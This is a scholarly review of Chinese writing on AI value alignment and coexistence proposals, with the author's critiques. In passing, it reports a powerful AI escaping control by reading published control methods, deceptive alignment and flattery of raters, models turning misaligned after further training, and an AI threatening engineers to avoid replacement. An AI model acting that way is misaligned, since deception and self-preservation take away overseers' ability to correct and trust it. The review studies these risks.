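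In the original manuscript, Liu argues that words such as "dignity" and "interests" are too easy to twist, and that a clever robot could escape any rule about protecting humans by redefining "human". Liu also criticises people who see AI as a tool, because they assume that humans are rational when emotion and intuition drive much of human behaviour. Others, such as Zeng Yi, see AI as a partner and want it to have emotions, but Liu thinks they consider only kind ones. Liu argues that an AI must also understand malice, or it cannot tell why it should refuse to put arsenic in a sugar jar but may put cockroach poison in a box marked "poison".

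Liu's main argument is that attempts to control a powerful AI will fail because the methods are not secret. In religious stories, the creator controls human beings partly because they do not know how they were made. But people have published how they build AI, how they plan to control it and how it might escape, and a powerful AI with internet access could read all of this. Liu concludes that people should instead negotiate openly with future AI and agree on values that both can accept.

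Liu suggests exploring, changing and creating as values. These goals have no end, so even a superintelligence could not complete them. Liu also thinks they can be measured. Liu guesses that people might remain useful partners because of their consciousness, emotions or creativity.

The argument from secrecy is weaker than it seems, because knowing how a safeguard works is not always enough to defeat it. The methods behind most encryption, for example, are public. An AI that had read everything people wrote about trust would also know what to say in a negotiation. The proposal has another drawback for people. Liu imagines AI helping to unify human values "gently" through education and behaviour modification, and measuring how much each person explores, changes and creates. Someone who spends a lifetime caring for a sick relative might score badly on such a measure.

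Wang Yanfei and colleagues describe Chinese research as starting with one-way technical alignment, then turning to interaction between people and AI, and recently to value coexistence. But the date of the manuscript shows that Liu was proposing a two-way process before Yi and Xie's paper appeared, so these ideas overlapped from the start.

### From what people prefer to what a machine ought to do

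Most alignment training relies on facts about people, such as which of two answers they prefer. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be, so an answer is not right just because a million people prefer it. Chinese philosophers debated Hume's argument around 2000, and writers on alignment returned to it because developers were turning preferences into rules for machines.

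Yan Kunru, a philosopher at South China Normal University, published two articles on alignment in 2024. One deals with how a machine can represent values. The other, *Exploration of Distributed Pathways for AI Value Alignment*, describes three tensions. People need an ethical consensus but hold different values, rules are abstract while each use of AI is particular, and humanity's ultimate aims may conflict with what people want now. Yan proposes a moral minimum, under which developers should respect basic ethical limits and ensure that AI does not harm human rights. This avoids Hume's problem because people would decide on the minimum instead of deriving it from data, but they would still have to agree on where to set it.

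Three philosophers from Northeastern University in Shenyang doubt that a machine could hold moral rules. In *Distributed Moral Mechanism*, Cheng Haidong, Hu and Chen (2024) examine attempts to program moral rules top-down, let machines learn morality bottom-up, or combine the two. All of these have trouble translating morals into code. In *Ethical Governance of AI*, Chen, Cheng and Hu (2024) ask whether ethics is computable at all. They would prefer norms to develop as people and AI systems act together.

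Other scholars were more specific about which values they meant. Shen Xiangping (2024), in *Value Alignment and Human Value Consensus*, connects "value" with the "common values of all humanity", a phrase from Chinese diplomacy. Chu, Xia and Wu (2024), comparing Chinese and Western practice, hope alignment will include "legality, and ideology". Yan Hongxiu and Li Yang (2024), in *Is Value Alignment the Only Road to the Future?*, take protecting what it means to be human as the baseline. Although they all use the term "value alignment", a model aligned with official ideology could behave quite differently from one aligned with a philosopher's idea of being human.

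### How people acquire morals

Two years after proposing negotiations with AI, Liu Chao returned to using human values as the standard. Jin and Liu (2025) argue in *From Human Mind to Artificial Intelligence* that engineers should first understand how people acquire values and make moral decisions.

Jin and Liu compare training methods with theories of child development. Children learn values partly from reward and punishment, much as a model does in reinforcement learning. But the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg found that children also construct morality for themselves. They begin by avoiding punishment and later understand social agreements and general principles. Jin and Liu see a parallel in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine has to work out what people want by interacting with them, rather than being told its goal. Two models, like two children,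 can draw different lessons from the same experience.

Jin and Liu also use dual-process theory, which explains moral judgement through a fast, emotional system and a slow, reasoning one. They think most alignment work imitates only the slow system, so an AI may make choices that are reasonable but offend human feeling. They also mention evidence against the theory, such as an experiment in which many people weighed up the greater good very quickly. They therefore want AI to recognise social situations as well as emotions.

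Jin and Liu propose to use psychology in four ways:

- Surveys and experiments would show what people value in different cultures.
- Models would have several motives, including empathy, moral belief, reputation and the hope of getting something in return.
- They would learn to infer what other people think and feel.
- They would practise in simulated societies that punish selfishness and reward cooperation.

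The motives are the weakest point, because a model with a concern for reputation might behave well only because others are watching, as some people do. Jin and Liu themselves warn of "deceptive alignment", in which an AI pleases its supervisors to earn rewards. They are more careful about Hume's problem, writing that psychology describes people's actual preferences and cannot replace the ethical debate over which values are justified.

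### A brother, a cyclist and the police

An example shows where Yi and Xie's approach differs from Jin and Liu's. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her brother injured a cyclist, drove away, and wants her to tell the police he was at home. She asks the chatbot to write the statement. She owes her brother loyalty, and in the *Analects* Confucius says that fathers and sons should cover for each other, but the law forbids her to lie to the police.

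Yi and Xie would test a general rule, such as "AI may help users deceive the police to protect relatives". If every model followed it, statements from families would become worthless and investigations would fail. Most people would also object, since anyone could be the cyclist. The rule fails, so the chatbot should refuse to write the statement. What it has learned from users could still affect how it refuses, and it might acknowledge her loyalty and suggest that she go with her brother to a lawyer.

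Jin and Liu would start with the woman's conflict, and have the chatbot recognise her fear and her attachment to her brother, consider the cyclist's injuries, and take account of how people in her society see family duty. This would probably produce a more humane conversation, but it would not settle whether the chatbot should write the statement. A survey might find that most people in her society would lie for a brother. Jin and Liu accept that such a finding would not justify the lie, so they too need a rule from ethics or law. Wang Shao supports this in *The Alignment of AI Ethics Governance and AI Rule of Law*, arguing that value alignment cannot be completed within ethics alone.

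The result changes if the woman asks only whether she may stay silent. A rule that lets AI advise silence would hardly cause a collapse, because courts function even where the law excuses close relatives from testifying. A rule that tells AI to advise her to come forward would not cause one either. Both rules pass Yi and Xie's test, so it cannot choose between them. Here psychology is more useful, because it can show what each choice would mean to her and her family. *["Value Alignment" or "Reason Alignment"?]* is not needed to see the difficulty, but its argument applies: 

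according to this 2025 article, theories that explain right action through values have trouble accommodating duties, and the woman has a duty on each side.

### Alignment inside the company

In *Research on value alignment mechanism of large language models*, the management scholars Cheng Cong, Chen and Yan (2025) argue that a company's model must fit the intentions of the company's decision-makers as well as the norms of society. They describe the two sides with terms from the sociologist Max Weber. Formal rationality concerns whether a method is logical and calculable, and substantive rationality concerns whether an action serves moral and other values. The scholars combine high and low levels of each to define four states.

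| State | Formal rationality | Substantive rationality | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical drift | High | Low | Amazon's system that tracks workers' speed and issues automatic warnings |
| Value priority | Low | High | Alibaba's use of models to cut packaging and emissions in deliveries |
| Alignment failure | Low | Low | Amazon's recruitment tool, which tended to reject women |
| Dynamic alignment | High | High | Tencent's medical imaging system, which also supports doctors in remote areas |

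Technical drift is the most useful of the four. Amazon's tracking system did what managers wanted, so it would count as aligned under a definition based only on the user's intentions. Cheng and colleagues can explain why it was not aligned. They say dynamic alignment requires that people can understand and control the model, that the company states its values precisely, and that the results fit social norms.

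The examples are less convincing. Amazon gave up the recruitment tool years before ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence about large language models. Cheng and colleagues place Google's Pathways medical system under value priority, which means low formal rationality, yet praise its efficiency and data processing. Both Amazon cases are failures, while the Tencent case is a success. Cheng and colleagues also discuss a mild Chinese failure, in which the shopping site Taobao kept recommending similar products until it improved its system. They acknowledge that the high-low division is crude and that they lack detailed data from companies.

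In August 2026 Wang Yanfei and colleagues still described Chinese research on alignment in companies as at an early stage. They widened the group whose values matter to include employees, customers, suppliers, regulators and the public. In their account, alignment continues for as long as a company uses a system. Developers build values into the model, managers assign responsibility and arrange audits, and users' feedback leads to further corrections.

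The review's evidence mostly concerns employees and customers. Some studies found that fair and transparent systems increase trust, while systems that invade privacy lead workers to hide knowledge from their employers. However, one study found that disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust. Few of these studies measured alignment as a whole. A system that seems fair to staff can still leak their data, but the review points out that researchers usually treat a narrower measure, such as whether staff consider an algorithm fair, as a sign of alignment.

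Wang Yanfei and colleagues also think that existing measures rely too much on Western ideas of individual rights. They suggest drawing on the Confucian virtues of benevolence, righteousness, propriety, wisdom and trustworthiness, and giving more weight to collective interests and harmonious relations. Yi and Xie had already matched righteousness and trustworthiness with fairness and honesty, which appear in many Western guidelines. A Chinese measure would differ more clearly from Western ones if it assessed, for example, whether a system had damaged relations between colleagues, which a test of individual rights could miss.

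## 2024 to 2026: Chinese objections to aligning AI with human values

While value alignment was becoming a common research term in China, some authors argued that it rests on a mistake. Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks humans set a bad example for machines. Liu Yongmou, a philosopher of technology at Renmin University, asks whether alignment is necessary. Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at Tencent Research Institute, calls the concept false. Xu Yingjin, who argued in 2023 that ChatGPT cannot recognise its own ignorance, has since argued that language models cannot tell a harmless cultural assumption from a prejudice.

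How far these objections apply depends on the stage of training. A model absorbs both people's knowledge and their faults while it learns to predict human writing, and alignment training comes later. Besides reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers can use Constitutional AI, a method from the American company Anthropic. The company writes a set of principles, and the model criticises and revises its own answers using those principles, which produces examples for further training.

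### Zhao Tingyang: human beings as a bad example

Zhao was writing about superintelligence several years before ChatGPT. Jeffrey Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* summarises an early essay that sets out conditions for making superintelligence safe. Energy would have to be so plentiful that people and machines did not compete for it. Engineers would have to build in a kind of bomb that destroyed the system if it tried to change its own program. The world would also need a new political order, which Zhao calls tianxia (天下, "all under heaven").

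Zhao returned to these ideas in a 2022 book. In a review of it, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhou Xuejian explains that Zhao saw the danger in self-consciousness rather than ability. A machine with a will of its own could rewrite its programs, and even society's rules, to suit itself. A tianxia system would have the global authority to limit such risks. Zhao already considered people the most dangerous creatures on earth, because free will makes every evil possible, and he concluded that a machine with free will would be a mortal threat. By 2025 he was using the same low opinion of humanity to argue about what people should teach machines.

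Zhao spoke at Tsinghua University on the morning of 23 June 2025, after the computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner. *Will I Miss the Future If I Doze Off at an AI Forum?* (Li Qiang, 2025), a report for *China Youth Daily*, describes both talks. Yao said that some models had already shown they could deceive people, and called for work on alignment and on ways of evaluating it. Zhao then asked whether AI needed to align with people in the first place. He said people had done all the "bad things" on earth, while other living things had done nothing bad beyond their biological needs.

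The Shanghai news site The Paper published an edited transcript on 4 July under the title "The Ethical and Thinking Limits of AI". In a translated passage that nfultz (2026) posted on a forum, Zhao calls human nature "selfish, greedy, and cruel" and warns that aligning AI with it risks the suicide of the human species. The post adds that English-language researchers had not answered him. Zhao's argument runs as follows:

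1. Human nature is selfish, greedy and cruel, which is why almost every religion tells people to restrain their desires.
2. AI has no selfish genes, so it starts out closer to innocence than people do.
3. An AI that developers align with human values will learn those values by imitating people.
4. Alignment is therefore likely to turn a fairly harmless machine into a dangerous one.

The third premise is the weakest, because what people value differs from what they do. Xu Ben (2026), writing in *The Beijing News* about a speech by the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, points out that when Aristotle and Kant wrote about human ends, they meant the ends of people at their best, not every impulse of every person. Zhao relies on the same distinction, since the religions that restrain greed and the standard by which he condemns cruelty are also human. A model that learned those standards would learn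 human values without learning to be greedy. Xu Ben, however, was attacking people who speak as if all of humanity shared noble ends, so developers who answer Zhao in this way still have to say whose considered values they mean.

Alignment can also mean creating a system that acts as its user intends, which is how the computer scientist Jan Leike and colleagues, whom Xu Yingjin cites, define the problem. Such a system need not resemble its user, just as a greedy man may want an honest accountant. But it would also serve a cruel user faithfully. A *Los Angeles Times* opinion piece, *The real AI nightmare*, makes this the main worry and concludes, much as Zhao does, that "the real danger is us". A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that nobody can guarantee an AI will be compassionate to animals without being able to guarantee something about its behaviour. The reply also applies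 to Zhao, because anyone who wants a machine to be better than people needs a reliable way of shaping what it does.

The premise about selfish genes has some support. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) also holds that the danger of an advanced AI depends on whether it evolved by natural selection, a competition that tends to produce selfish creatures. But a language model has already learned from billions of human sentences when alignment training begins, so it is hardly innocent. A machine can also do great harm without being selfish. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence told to make paperclips takes apart the whole earth, including its people, for material.

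Zhao's objection therefore applies better to the first stage of training than to alignment. Developers use alignment training largely to suppress what a model has picked up from people, and a model trained without it would still imitate them. The objection does apply to human feedback in one respect, because raters reward the answers they like and people often like flattery, so a model can learn to exploit this human weakness.

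According to Li, Zhao also dismissed ethical rules for AI, arguing that ethics often fails to restrain people when they see a profit. He trusted people to keep control of AI, which he thought they could still do because they understand both themselves and current systems. He considered value alignment more dangerous than "intelligence alignment", which seems to mean matching how people think without copying what they want. At the same forum, Zeng Yi agreed that aligning AI towards humans was wrong, but he called for a joint alignment in which human values would also change.

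### Liu Yongmou: an unnecessary and dangerous attempt

Liu Yongmou's *What Is "AI Alignment"? And Is It Necessary?* appeared in *Social Sciences Weekly* after a conflict inside OpenAI made the term popular. Liu suspected the conflict might have been a publicity stunt. An algorithm engineer replied in February 2024 with a blog post, *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment*, which opens with a summary of Liu's article.

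According to this summary, Liu thinks alignment is often unnecessary because most machines can do their everyday work without understanding complex human values. Liu also sees no single target for alignment, since human values differ and change, and a robot pet dog should behave like a dog. In Liu's view, even a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash could choose at random or brake without solving a moral dilemma, provided that somebody takes responsibility for the accident.

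Liu argues that alignment is dangerous for three reasons. A machine that acts in an uncertain situation may do something nobody can reverse. It cannot take responsibility for what it has done. Once machines act by rules throughout society, people have to live as the machines require, and gradually lose their autonomy and inner life. Liu concludes that only people should make rules, and that they should stop any line of AI development that may harm them.

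The robot dog is a poor counterexample because its owner wants it to behave like a dog. A machine that does so is aligned with the owner's intentions. The point about responsibility is stronger, but it does not count against alignment. The March 2024 draft law by Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and colleagues placed liability on developers, providers and users, and a developer who is liable for harm has more reason to align a system.

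The engineer had GPT-4 Turbo write both the summary and the first reply to Liu, and joked that the program did it better. The reply's main point is that alignment is a continuing process, which developers adjust as technology and social values change. Another point is that alignment is meant to keep people in charge, because an uncertain system can ask them for guidance or hand a decision back. A third is that people with different values can still share some principles.

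This answers the idea that alignment permanently hands decisions over to machines, but it is a weaker answer to the fear that people will adapt. A system can return a decision to a person only if it detects its own uncertainty, and a person who has stopped thinking about such decisions may approve whatever the system suggests.

The engineer's half of the post is closer to Liu's view. The engineer agrees that people must make the rules, but worries that the rule-makers are confused, and proposes that society insure against the harm models cause, with the state and those who profit paying for the insurance. The post also describes how Liu's fear could come true. Schools and censors adapt their systems to language models, people change their behaviour to suit those systems, and the next models learn from the changed behaviour. Sun and Wang call a similar process "reverse value alignment" and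 divide it into three stages: deception about values, the surrender of human sovereignty, and "reverse colonisation".

Liu's account of the methods, which names imitation and inference as the two main ones, is out of date. The engineer objects that Liu took the definition of alignment from a book published in 2020, before large language models spread. The fear about adaptation concerns how people use the finished product, whatever the training method, so better training alone would not remove it.

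### Wang Huanchao: a false concept

Wang Huanchao once defended value alignment as a problem that would take time to solve, but withdrew that defence in a 2026 essay, which Zilan Qian published in English translation with critical notes. The essay begins with OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which was dissolved in May 2024 after ten months. OpenAI had promised the team four years and a fifth of the company's computing power. Wang takes this as a sign that the concept itself may be unsound, but the closure mainly shows what OpenAI chose to fund.

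Wang's better argument is philosophical and has two premises. The first, taken from Isaiah Berlin, is that ultimate values such as liberty, equality and loyalty conflict and have no common measure. The second is that value alignment needs a stable set of values that engineers can copy from people into a machine. If both are true, engineers have nothing suitable to copy, and Wang concludes that value alignment is a "pseudo-concept".

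Wang also argues that because humanity has no elected spokesperson, a few American companies write values on everyone's behalf, which Wang calls "value ghostwriting". Wang adds that people and AI influence each other, since people who write with AI every day may come to see its style as good writing. For these reasons, Wang compares alignment to "security theatre", the airport rituals that make passengers feel safer without stopping terrorists.

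Wang reports that researchers at Berkeley found 67 conflicting principles in Anthropic's constitution, and that alignment training made models 8.3 to 14.7 per cent worse at some difficult tasks. Wang gives no references for these claims, so they are hard to assess. Even if the second figure is right, worse performance does not show that the concept of alignment is false. Qian suspects that the complaint about performance reflects a Chinese concern, since Chinese laboratories have less computing power to spare. Qian also finds the essay's criticism of alignment researchers too harsh.

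One Chinese reply is to look for a value that everyone shares. Gan Huaming and Peng Zeyu (2026) propose "natural justice", a rule from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each party treats similar encounters as rounds of one endless game. It cooperates in the first round and afterwards rewards or punishes the other side's conduct, but makes amends if it cheated. Gan and Peng argue that global consensus, John Rawls's thought experiment about choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society, and a thought experiment about social choice all lead to this rule. The rule may well be widely acceptable, but it doesn't specify, for example, which answer to a question about assisted dying would count as cooperation by a chatbot.

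A stronger reply starts from Wang's own alternative, deliberation. Wang wants companies to disclose who drafted their principles, who took part and how they settle conflicts, and to publish what they spend on alignment. Wang also wants sociologists, teachers and psychologists, rather than engineers, to lead research on how AI changes people. Suppose a city's residents deliberate and decide that the council's chatbot must present both sides of a local referendum. Engineers would still have to train the model to do this and check that it did, which is value alignment with a better mandate. The residents would only need to agree on what this chatbot should do, not on how to rank liberty and equality.

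So Wang does not show that the term is empty. The complaint about ghostwriting, however, applies directly to current methods, because a company chooses the raters, writes their instructions and, in Constitutional AI, chooses the principles. Yi and colleagues made a similar point about raters in 2023. The claim that engineers copy one fixed set of values into a blank machine describes current training much less accurately, since developers revise their principles and a model has absorbed many conflicting values before alignment begins.

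### Xu Yingjin: preconception and prejudice

Xu Yingjin (2025), in *The Philosophical Challenge That the "Human-Machine Alignment Problem" Poses to DeepSeek*, also begins with disagreement among users. He compares DeepSeek's way of dealing with it to the Zhou dynasty, which left much power to local lords, because users can download the model and train it to suit themselves. They can also remove its safeguards. He compares ChatGPT's approach to the Qin dynasty, which ruled from the centre, because the developer controls the model and imposes the same values on everybody. Xu wants a system that protects cultural diversity and still rejects extreme and harmful ideas.

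Xu distinguishes a preconception (qianjian, 前见) from a prejudice (pianjian, 偏见). A preconception is a quick, simplified classification that people use for unfamiliar things. Xu argues that evolution favoured such shortcuts because they save effort, and that they often work. He cites research by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer in which German students, relying on little more than how famous each city was, ranked American cities by population more accurately than American students did. Xu also draws on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that preconceptions make understanding possible as long as people remain willing to revise them.

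Xu defines prejudice as a preconception that someone keeps even when striking evidence contradicts it. The definition depends on how the person handles information, not on what the belief is about. The same belief could be a harmless first guess in one person and a prejudice in another, and a filter for offensive words could not detect that difference.

Xu illustrates the definition with a program that writes captions for photographs and has the preconception that couriers are usually in too much of a hurry. The program is given a picture of a courier politely handing over a parcel. If the caption describes a polite courier, the program has corrected itself, but if it describes a rushed one, the preconception has become a prejudice. Xu cites a study by Kankan Zhou and colleagues at Singapore Management University as evidence that most such programs could not make the correction. That study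 dates from 2022, however, so it provides little evidence about DeepSeek in 2025.

The example also shows that Xu's definition needs to separate a general expectation from a judgement about an individual. One polite courier does not disprove the belief that couriers are usually rushed, so the program could reasonably keep that belief and still describe this courier correctly. The definition also handles missing evidence poorly. If the program only ever saw pictures of rushed couriers, it would never see a counterexample, so its belief would never count as a prejudice, however unfair it was to couriers.

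Xu's case against language models can be put in four steps:

1. An aligned system must keep useful preconceptions and give up prejudices.
2. To do this it must revise its beliefs in context, sometimes because of a single counterexample from a trustworthy source.
3. Language models learn from text cut off from its source and context, and developers then reward or punish their output, much as behaviourist psychologists trained rats and pigeons.
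4. Such models therefore cannot achieve alignment, and general AI needs a different design.

Xu illustrates the second step with the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. The warrior Zhang Fei dismisses the strategist Kongming as a rustic but changes his mind after seeing him win one battle. Xu thinks people can change their minds after one event because they remember particular events and give more weight to sources they trust.

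Xu's own tests of chatbots gave mixed results. When he praised a novelist for describing village girls with a measure word normally used for clumps of plants, ChatGPT answered with remarks about personal space in different cultures, while DeepSeek explained the metaphor well. But when DeepSeek continued a story set in the late Han dynasty, it made members of a vulnerable group into villains until Xu objected. ChatGPT avoided the problem from the start. Xu also posed as an unmarried woman with a good income and her own home, whose parents wanted her to marry soon. DeepSeek advised her to put her own wishes first, which Xu considers a liberal answer that ignores Confucian duties to family and community.

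The marriage test shows that a model's default advice can favour one set of values, probably because of its training text. This is a real problem for current methods. The test does not show prejudice as Xu defines it, because he gave DeepSeek no counterexample to ignore. Whether the advice was misaligned depends on whose values the model should follow. The advice suited the woman Xu pretended to be, who was in no hurry to marry, but it would have disappointed her parents.

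The third step of the argument is the most doubtful. Training by reward describes how developers change a model, not what happens inside it. Natural selection also works on behaviour, and it produced minds that remember and reason. DeepSeek dropped the offensive plot once Xu objected, so it could respond to correction within a conversation. Xu replies that the user had imposed his values on it, but Zhang Fei also needed somebody else to prove him wrong. Xu's better point is that Zhang Fei remembered the lesson afterwards, while a conversation does not normally change the model. However, the limit he cites for ChatGPT's memory, about 4,000 characters, is out of date, as later systems can read whole books and store notes between conversations.

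Xu recommends designs in which separate parts handle perception, memory, prediction and planning. One is a six-part architecture by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, which Xu considers promising but too focused on images to deal with prejudices expressed in language. The other is the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System of Pei Wang, of Temple University, which lowers its confidence in a belief when it encounters a counterexample. This is closer to what the courier case requires, but Xu reports no test of it on that or any similar case.

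## 2024 to 2026: harmony and coexistence as alternatives to alignment

Some Chinese authors who criticized alignment also proposed a replacement. Most of them call it coexistence (gongsheng, 共生), which is also the biological term for symbiosis. The Beijing AI Principles had already used the word in 2019. Under this approach, people would arrange for humans and machines to live together and both benefit, and might change some of their own values in the process, instead of fitting machines to existing human values. Other authors draw on the Confucian idea of harmony. Authors often use the two words together, but a proposal for coexistence doesn't have to draw on Confucianism, and the most detailed one doesn't.

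### Xia Yonghong's argument

Xia, who works on the philosophy of cognitive science at Beijing Normal University's Zhuhai campus, submitted his paper in March 2024 and published it in January 2025. He proposes "value coexistence" (jiazhi gongsheng, 价值共生), or "value symbiosis" in his English abstract.

Xia begins by separating two reasons why a machine may fail to do what people want. A limited AI follows the words of an instruction but misses the intention behind them, while a superintelligence would understand the intention but could follow its own instead. Xia uses "alignment" only for the first problem, and he reads Bostrom's paperclip story as an example of it. Someone who asks for as many paperclips as possible also means, without saying so, that the machine should leave alone the resources people need to live. On his reading, the machine is dangerous because it is too stupid to understand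 this.

Developers can convey such unspoken values in two ways. They can represent the values inside the machine, as logical rules or as patterns that a network learns from labelled examples, or they can reward behaviour that matches what people want, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both methods require the machine to have common sense. Xia, following the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, thinks neither method can supply it.

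One difficulty is acquiring common sense in the first place, because much of it is skill rather than fact. For example, people know how far to stand from a stranger in a lift, and good nurses move people patiently and adjust to small signs of discomfort. According to Xia, most of this is unwritten, and rewards are too crude a signal to teach it to something without a body.

The other difficulty is knowing which piece of common sense matters at a given moment. Xia retells Daniel Dennett's story about robots that must fetch a battery from a room where it sits on a cart with a time bomb. The first robot pulls out the cart with the bomb still on it. The second works out the consequences of its actions, but it is still deducing trivial ones when the bomb explodes. The third sorts the consequences into relevant and irrelevant, which also takes too long.

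People seldom get stuck like this. Dreyfus attributes this to their bodies, which give them needs that make some facts matter more than others. Xia therefore turns to embodied AI, in which intelligence grows out of a body's contact with its surroundings, and to "enactive" AI, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke's proposal that the machine also be fragile. A living thing must keep itself going, so it has to tell what helps it from what harms it, and Xia takes this to be the source of all value. An enactive machine would maintain itself similarly and form its own values from the bottom up.

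These values might be hostile to people. By Xia's own argument, nobody could then install better ones as code or train them in through feedback alone. He therefore wants designers to follow two principles:

- Mutual benefit means that humans and machines each gain from the other's existence, so that each side flourishes only if the other does.
- Mutual recognition means that each side accepts the other as valuable in itself as well as useful.

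The first principle deals with competition. Two species that occupy the same niche may compete until one dies out, so Xia would give machines a different niche, such as the desert, or different work. Machines could carry bricks and sweep floors while people write poetry and do philosophy. Each side would also supply something the other could not produce, for example data processing in exchange for electricity.

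The second principle is needed because people also fight over religion and ideology. Xia draws on the German philosopher Axel Honneth, who explains many conflicts as struggles for recognition, and on Charles Taylor's "politics of difference", which respects what is particular to each person and group. Recognition requires some shared world, since nobody can honour a poet without thinking poetry matters. Machines would therefore need a capacity for fellow feeling. Xia adapts Zhao Tingyang's term for such understanding across communities.

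The argument about common sense is less convincing now. Language models can usually infer what a request leaves unsaid, and a chatbot can give sensible advice about lifts without any physical experience of them. Yuan Yulin's sentences about tables suggest that this is because writing contains far more everyday knowledge than writers meant to record. Nursing is a better example for Xia, since describing a gentle movement is different from making one. But if developers can align machines that have no bodies, they have less reason to build fragile machines with values of their own, and Xia's remedy partly creates the danger he wants to manage. He acknowledges this, describing a spiral in which each innovation removes one risk and brings another. He declines to choose between alignment and coexistence because he thinks they belong to different technologies.

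### What an engineer would do differently

An engineer who followed Xia would start with a machine's needs rather than its answers. Xia writes that machines could be made to prefer deserts, and it is more consistent to read this as a claim about their bodies. A machine that ran on sunlight and rusted in damp air would have its own reasons to live in a desert. If someone had to install the preference instead, Xia would seem to be bringing alignment back under another name. The engineer would also deliberately leave gaps in the machine's abilities, because Xia says that a superintelligence must not control the production of every resource or become more general than people.

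Most of the protection depends on that limit, which is hard to reconcile with the word "superintelligence". Mutual benefit restrains a stronger party only while it would lose more than it gained by harming the weaker one. A superintelligence that could run power stations would no longer need people for electricity, so somebody would have to keep it dependent, which is a form of control. Mutual benefit can also be very unequal. Farmers and cattle depend on each other, and there are far more cattle than there would be without farming, but the cattle have no say in the arrangement.

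Recognition would be a stronger bond, because it would not lapse when people stopped being useful. Xia explains why machines should have it, but not how to test whether a machine has it or only imitates it. The Berggruen Institute's *How to Digitalize Confucianism on a Planetary Scale* attributes the European peace of 1648 to a balance of military power that had made further fighting unprofitable for all sides, whatever their constitutions or religions. If that is right, respect between very unequal parties may not last.

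Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) take an approach closer to engineering in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*. One co-author is Liu Chao, who in 2023 had suggested negotiating with AI. They want humans and AI to shape values together, but they leave the ultimate decision with humans. Automated tests would look for places where a system's values depart from human ones, trace the cause inside the system and correct it. Developers would also give the system a sense of self and the ability to understand other minds and empathize with them. Zeng and colleagues warn that an AI could use this understanding to deceive people, so they also want outside supervision.

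Bostrom compared humanity's position under a superintelligence to that of gorillas, whose fate depends on people. Zeng and colleagues reply that gorillas never had an effective way to shape human behaviour, while people can still shape the machines they build. This is a good reason to act early, but it makes the relationship less mutual than their paper's title suggests. Zeng and colleagues want human values to adapt as AI develops, but they also want people to make the final decisions. They do not explain what should happen if a superintelligence proposes a change in values that most people reject.

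### When people adapt to the machine

Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai, calls for "double alignment", in which large models align with humans and humans also align with large models (Gao, 2024). Gao bases this idea on Gadamer's "fusion of horizons", in which two parties come to understand each other by widening their points of view.

Sun and Wang, of Southeast University in Nanjing, see the same movement as a danger. In their account of "reverse value alignment", published in May 2026, they compare people and AI to the master and servant in a famous passage by the German philosopher Hegel. The master gives the orders but gradually comes to depend on the servant. They describe the process in three stages:

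- Deception comes first. A model may learn to give testers the answers they want, and companies may present an untested product as ethical. People cannot see inside the system, so they assume that alignment has worked.
- People then surrender sovereignty over their values. They phrase their questions in the way a program handles best, start to think in the same way, and consult the system when forming moral views.
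- In reverse colonisation, society pushes aside whatever nobody can compute and favours ways of thinking that resemble the machine's. The machine does not have to intend any of this.

Sun and Wang cite some evidence for the first stage, a 2025 study in which researchers trained apparently well-aligned models further on computer code, after which the models behaved badly in many other areas. Their argument for the later stages depends mostly on Hegel and on theorists of technology such as Bruno Latour. Researchers could test these stages by following heavy and infrequent chatbot users for a year and comparing how their moral judgements change. *The message hidden within the pattern* (2026), by a philosopher at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, raises the same worry in English, describing a "reverse alignment problem" in which people become more machine-like so that machines fit them more easily.

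In an earlier article, *Humanistic Considerations in Value Alignment for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Models*, Lin Aijun and Chang Yunfan (2024) write that most alignment methods rely on cybernetics, the science of control, and that this may create new ethical risks. They blame alignment's division between subject and object, in which a person knows and acts and the machine is acted on, and ask designers of alignment methods to replace this division with a "symbiotic relationship". This could mean treating the machine as a second subject, or studying a person and a machine as one system because each changes the other. An engineer could take the second approach today without deciding whether a machine is a subject.

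Sun and Wang choose the first meaning and want a balanced structure of two subjects, humans and AI. They would align three other things before values. The first is standing. People would treat AI as an equal partner in dialogue, though only as an idea, because Sun and Wang accept that present systems are at most "quasi-subjects". Testers would give people and AI shared tasks and planned conflicts, and the law would place AI in the chain of responsibility and could sanction it. The second is ways of knowing, which means giving AI a body and several senses. The third is lifespan. Sun and Wang think that human values come from living a limited life, so they would limit AI as well. A "decay function" would slowly reduce a system's performance until it stopped working, and other limits would apply to its abilities, social influence, computing power and data.

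The limits on computing power and data are the most practical proposal, and a regulator could impose them even if AI were only a tool. The decay function conflicts with evidence that Sun and Wang themselves present, a report by Anthropic that they cite as showing that an AI had threatened engineers to avoid being replaced. A machine that cared enough about its existence to learn from its mortality might also fight it. The same objection applies to Xia's fragile machines. If people already defer to AI too much, calling it an equal may make them defer more. Sun and Wang answer that AI's influence would at least become visible, so people could govern it. Cheng Le and Gong Xuan (2026), by contrast, want AI governance to stay human-centred, so that AI puts human welfare first.

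In *Philosophical AI* (2026), Sun Xiangchen, a philosopher at Fudan, and Jia Zihan and Zhang Qi of Microsoft AI Asia write that alignment is far from enough to restrain AI and that coexistence may be "the only way out". Sun has tried out a form of coexistence. Engineers at Microsoft AI Asia built one AI agent from his writings and another from those of a well-known American philosopher, and the two agents debated family and gender. Early versions kept repeating the same points. After several rounds of adjustment, Sun's agent produced the phrase "a rooted freedom", which Sun had never used but found consistent with his theory.

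The English abstract translates "coexistence" here as "co-working", which describes the experiment better because Sun Xiangchen judged what the agent wrote and engineers altered the agent, which had no say in either. Sun also asks who owns an idea like "rooted freedom", but leaves the question open. As a historical precedent, he cites the early belief that human beings form a triad with heaven and earth and must take the other powers into account, as the Shang dynasty did by consulting oracle bones before making decisions. Zhang Qingxiong, also at Fudan, had used the same practice as a warning against letting AI decide.

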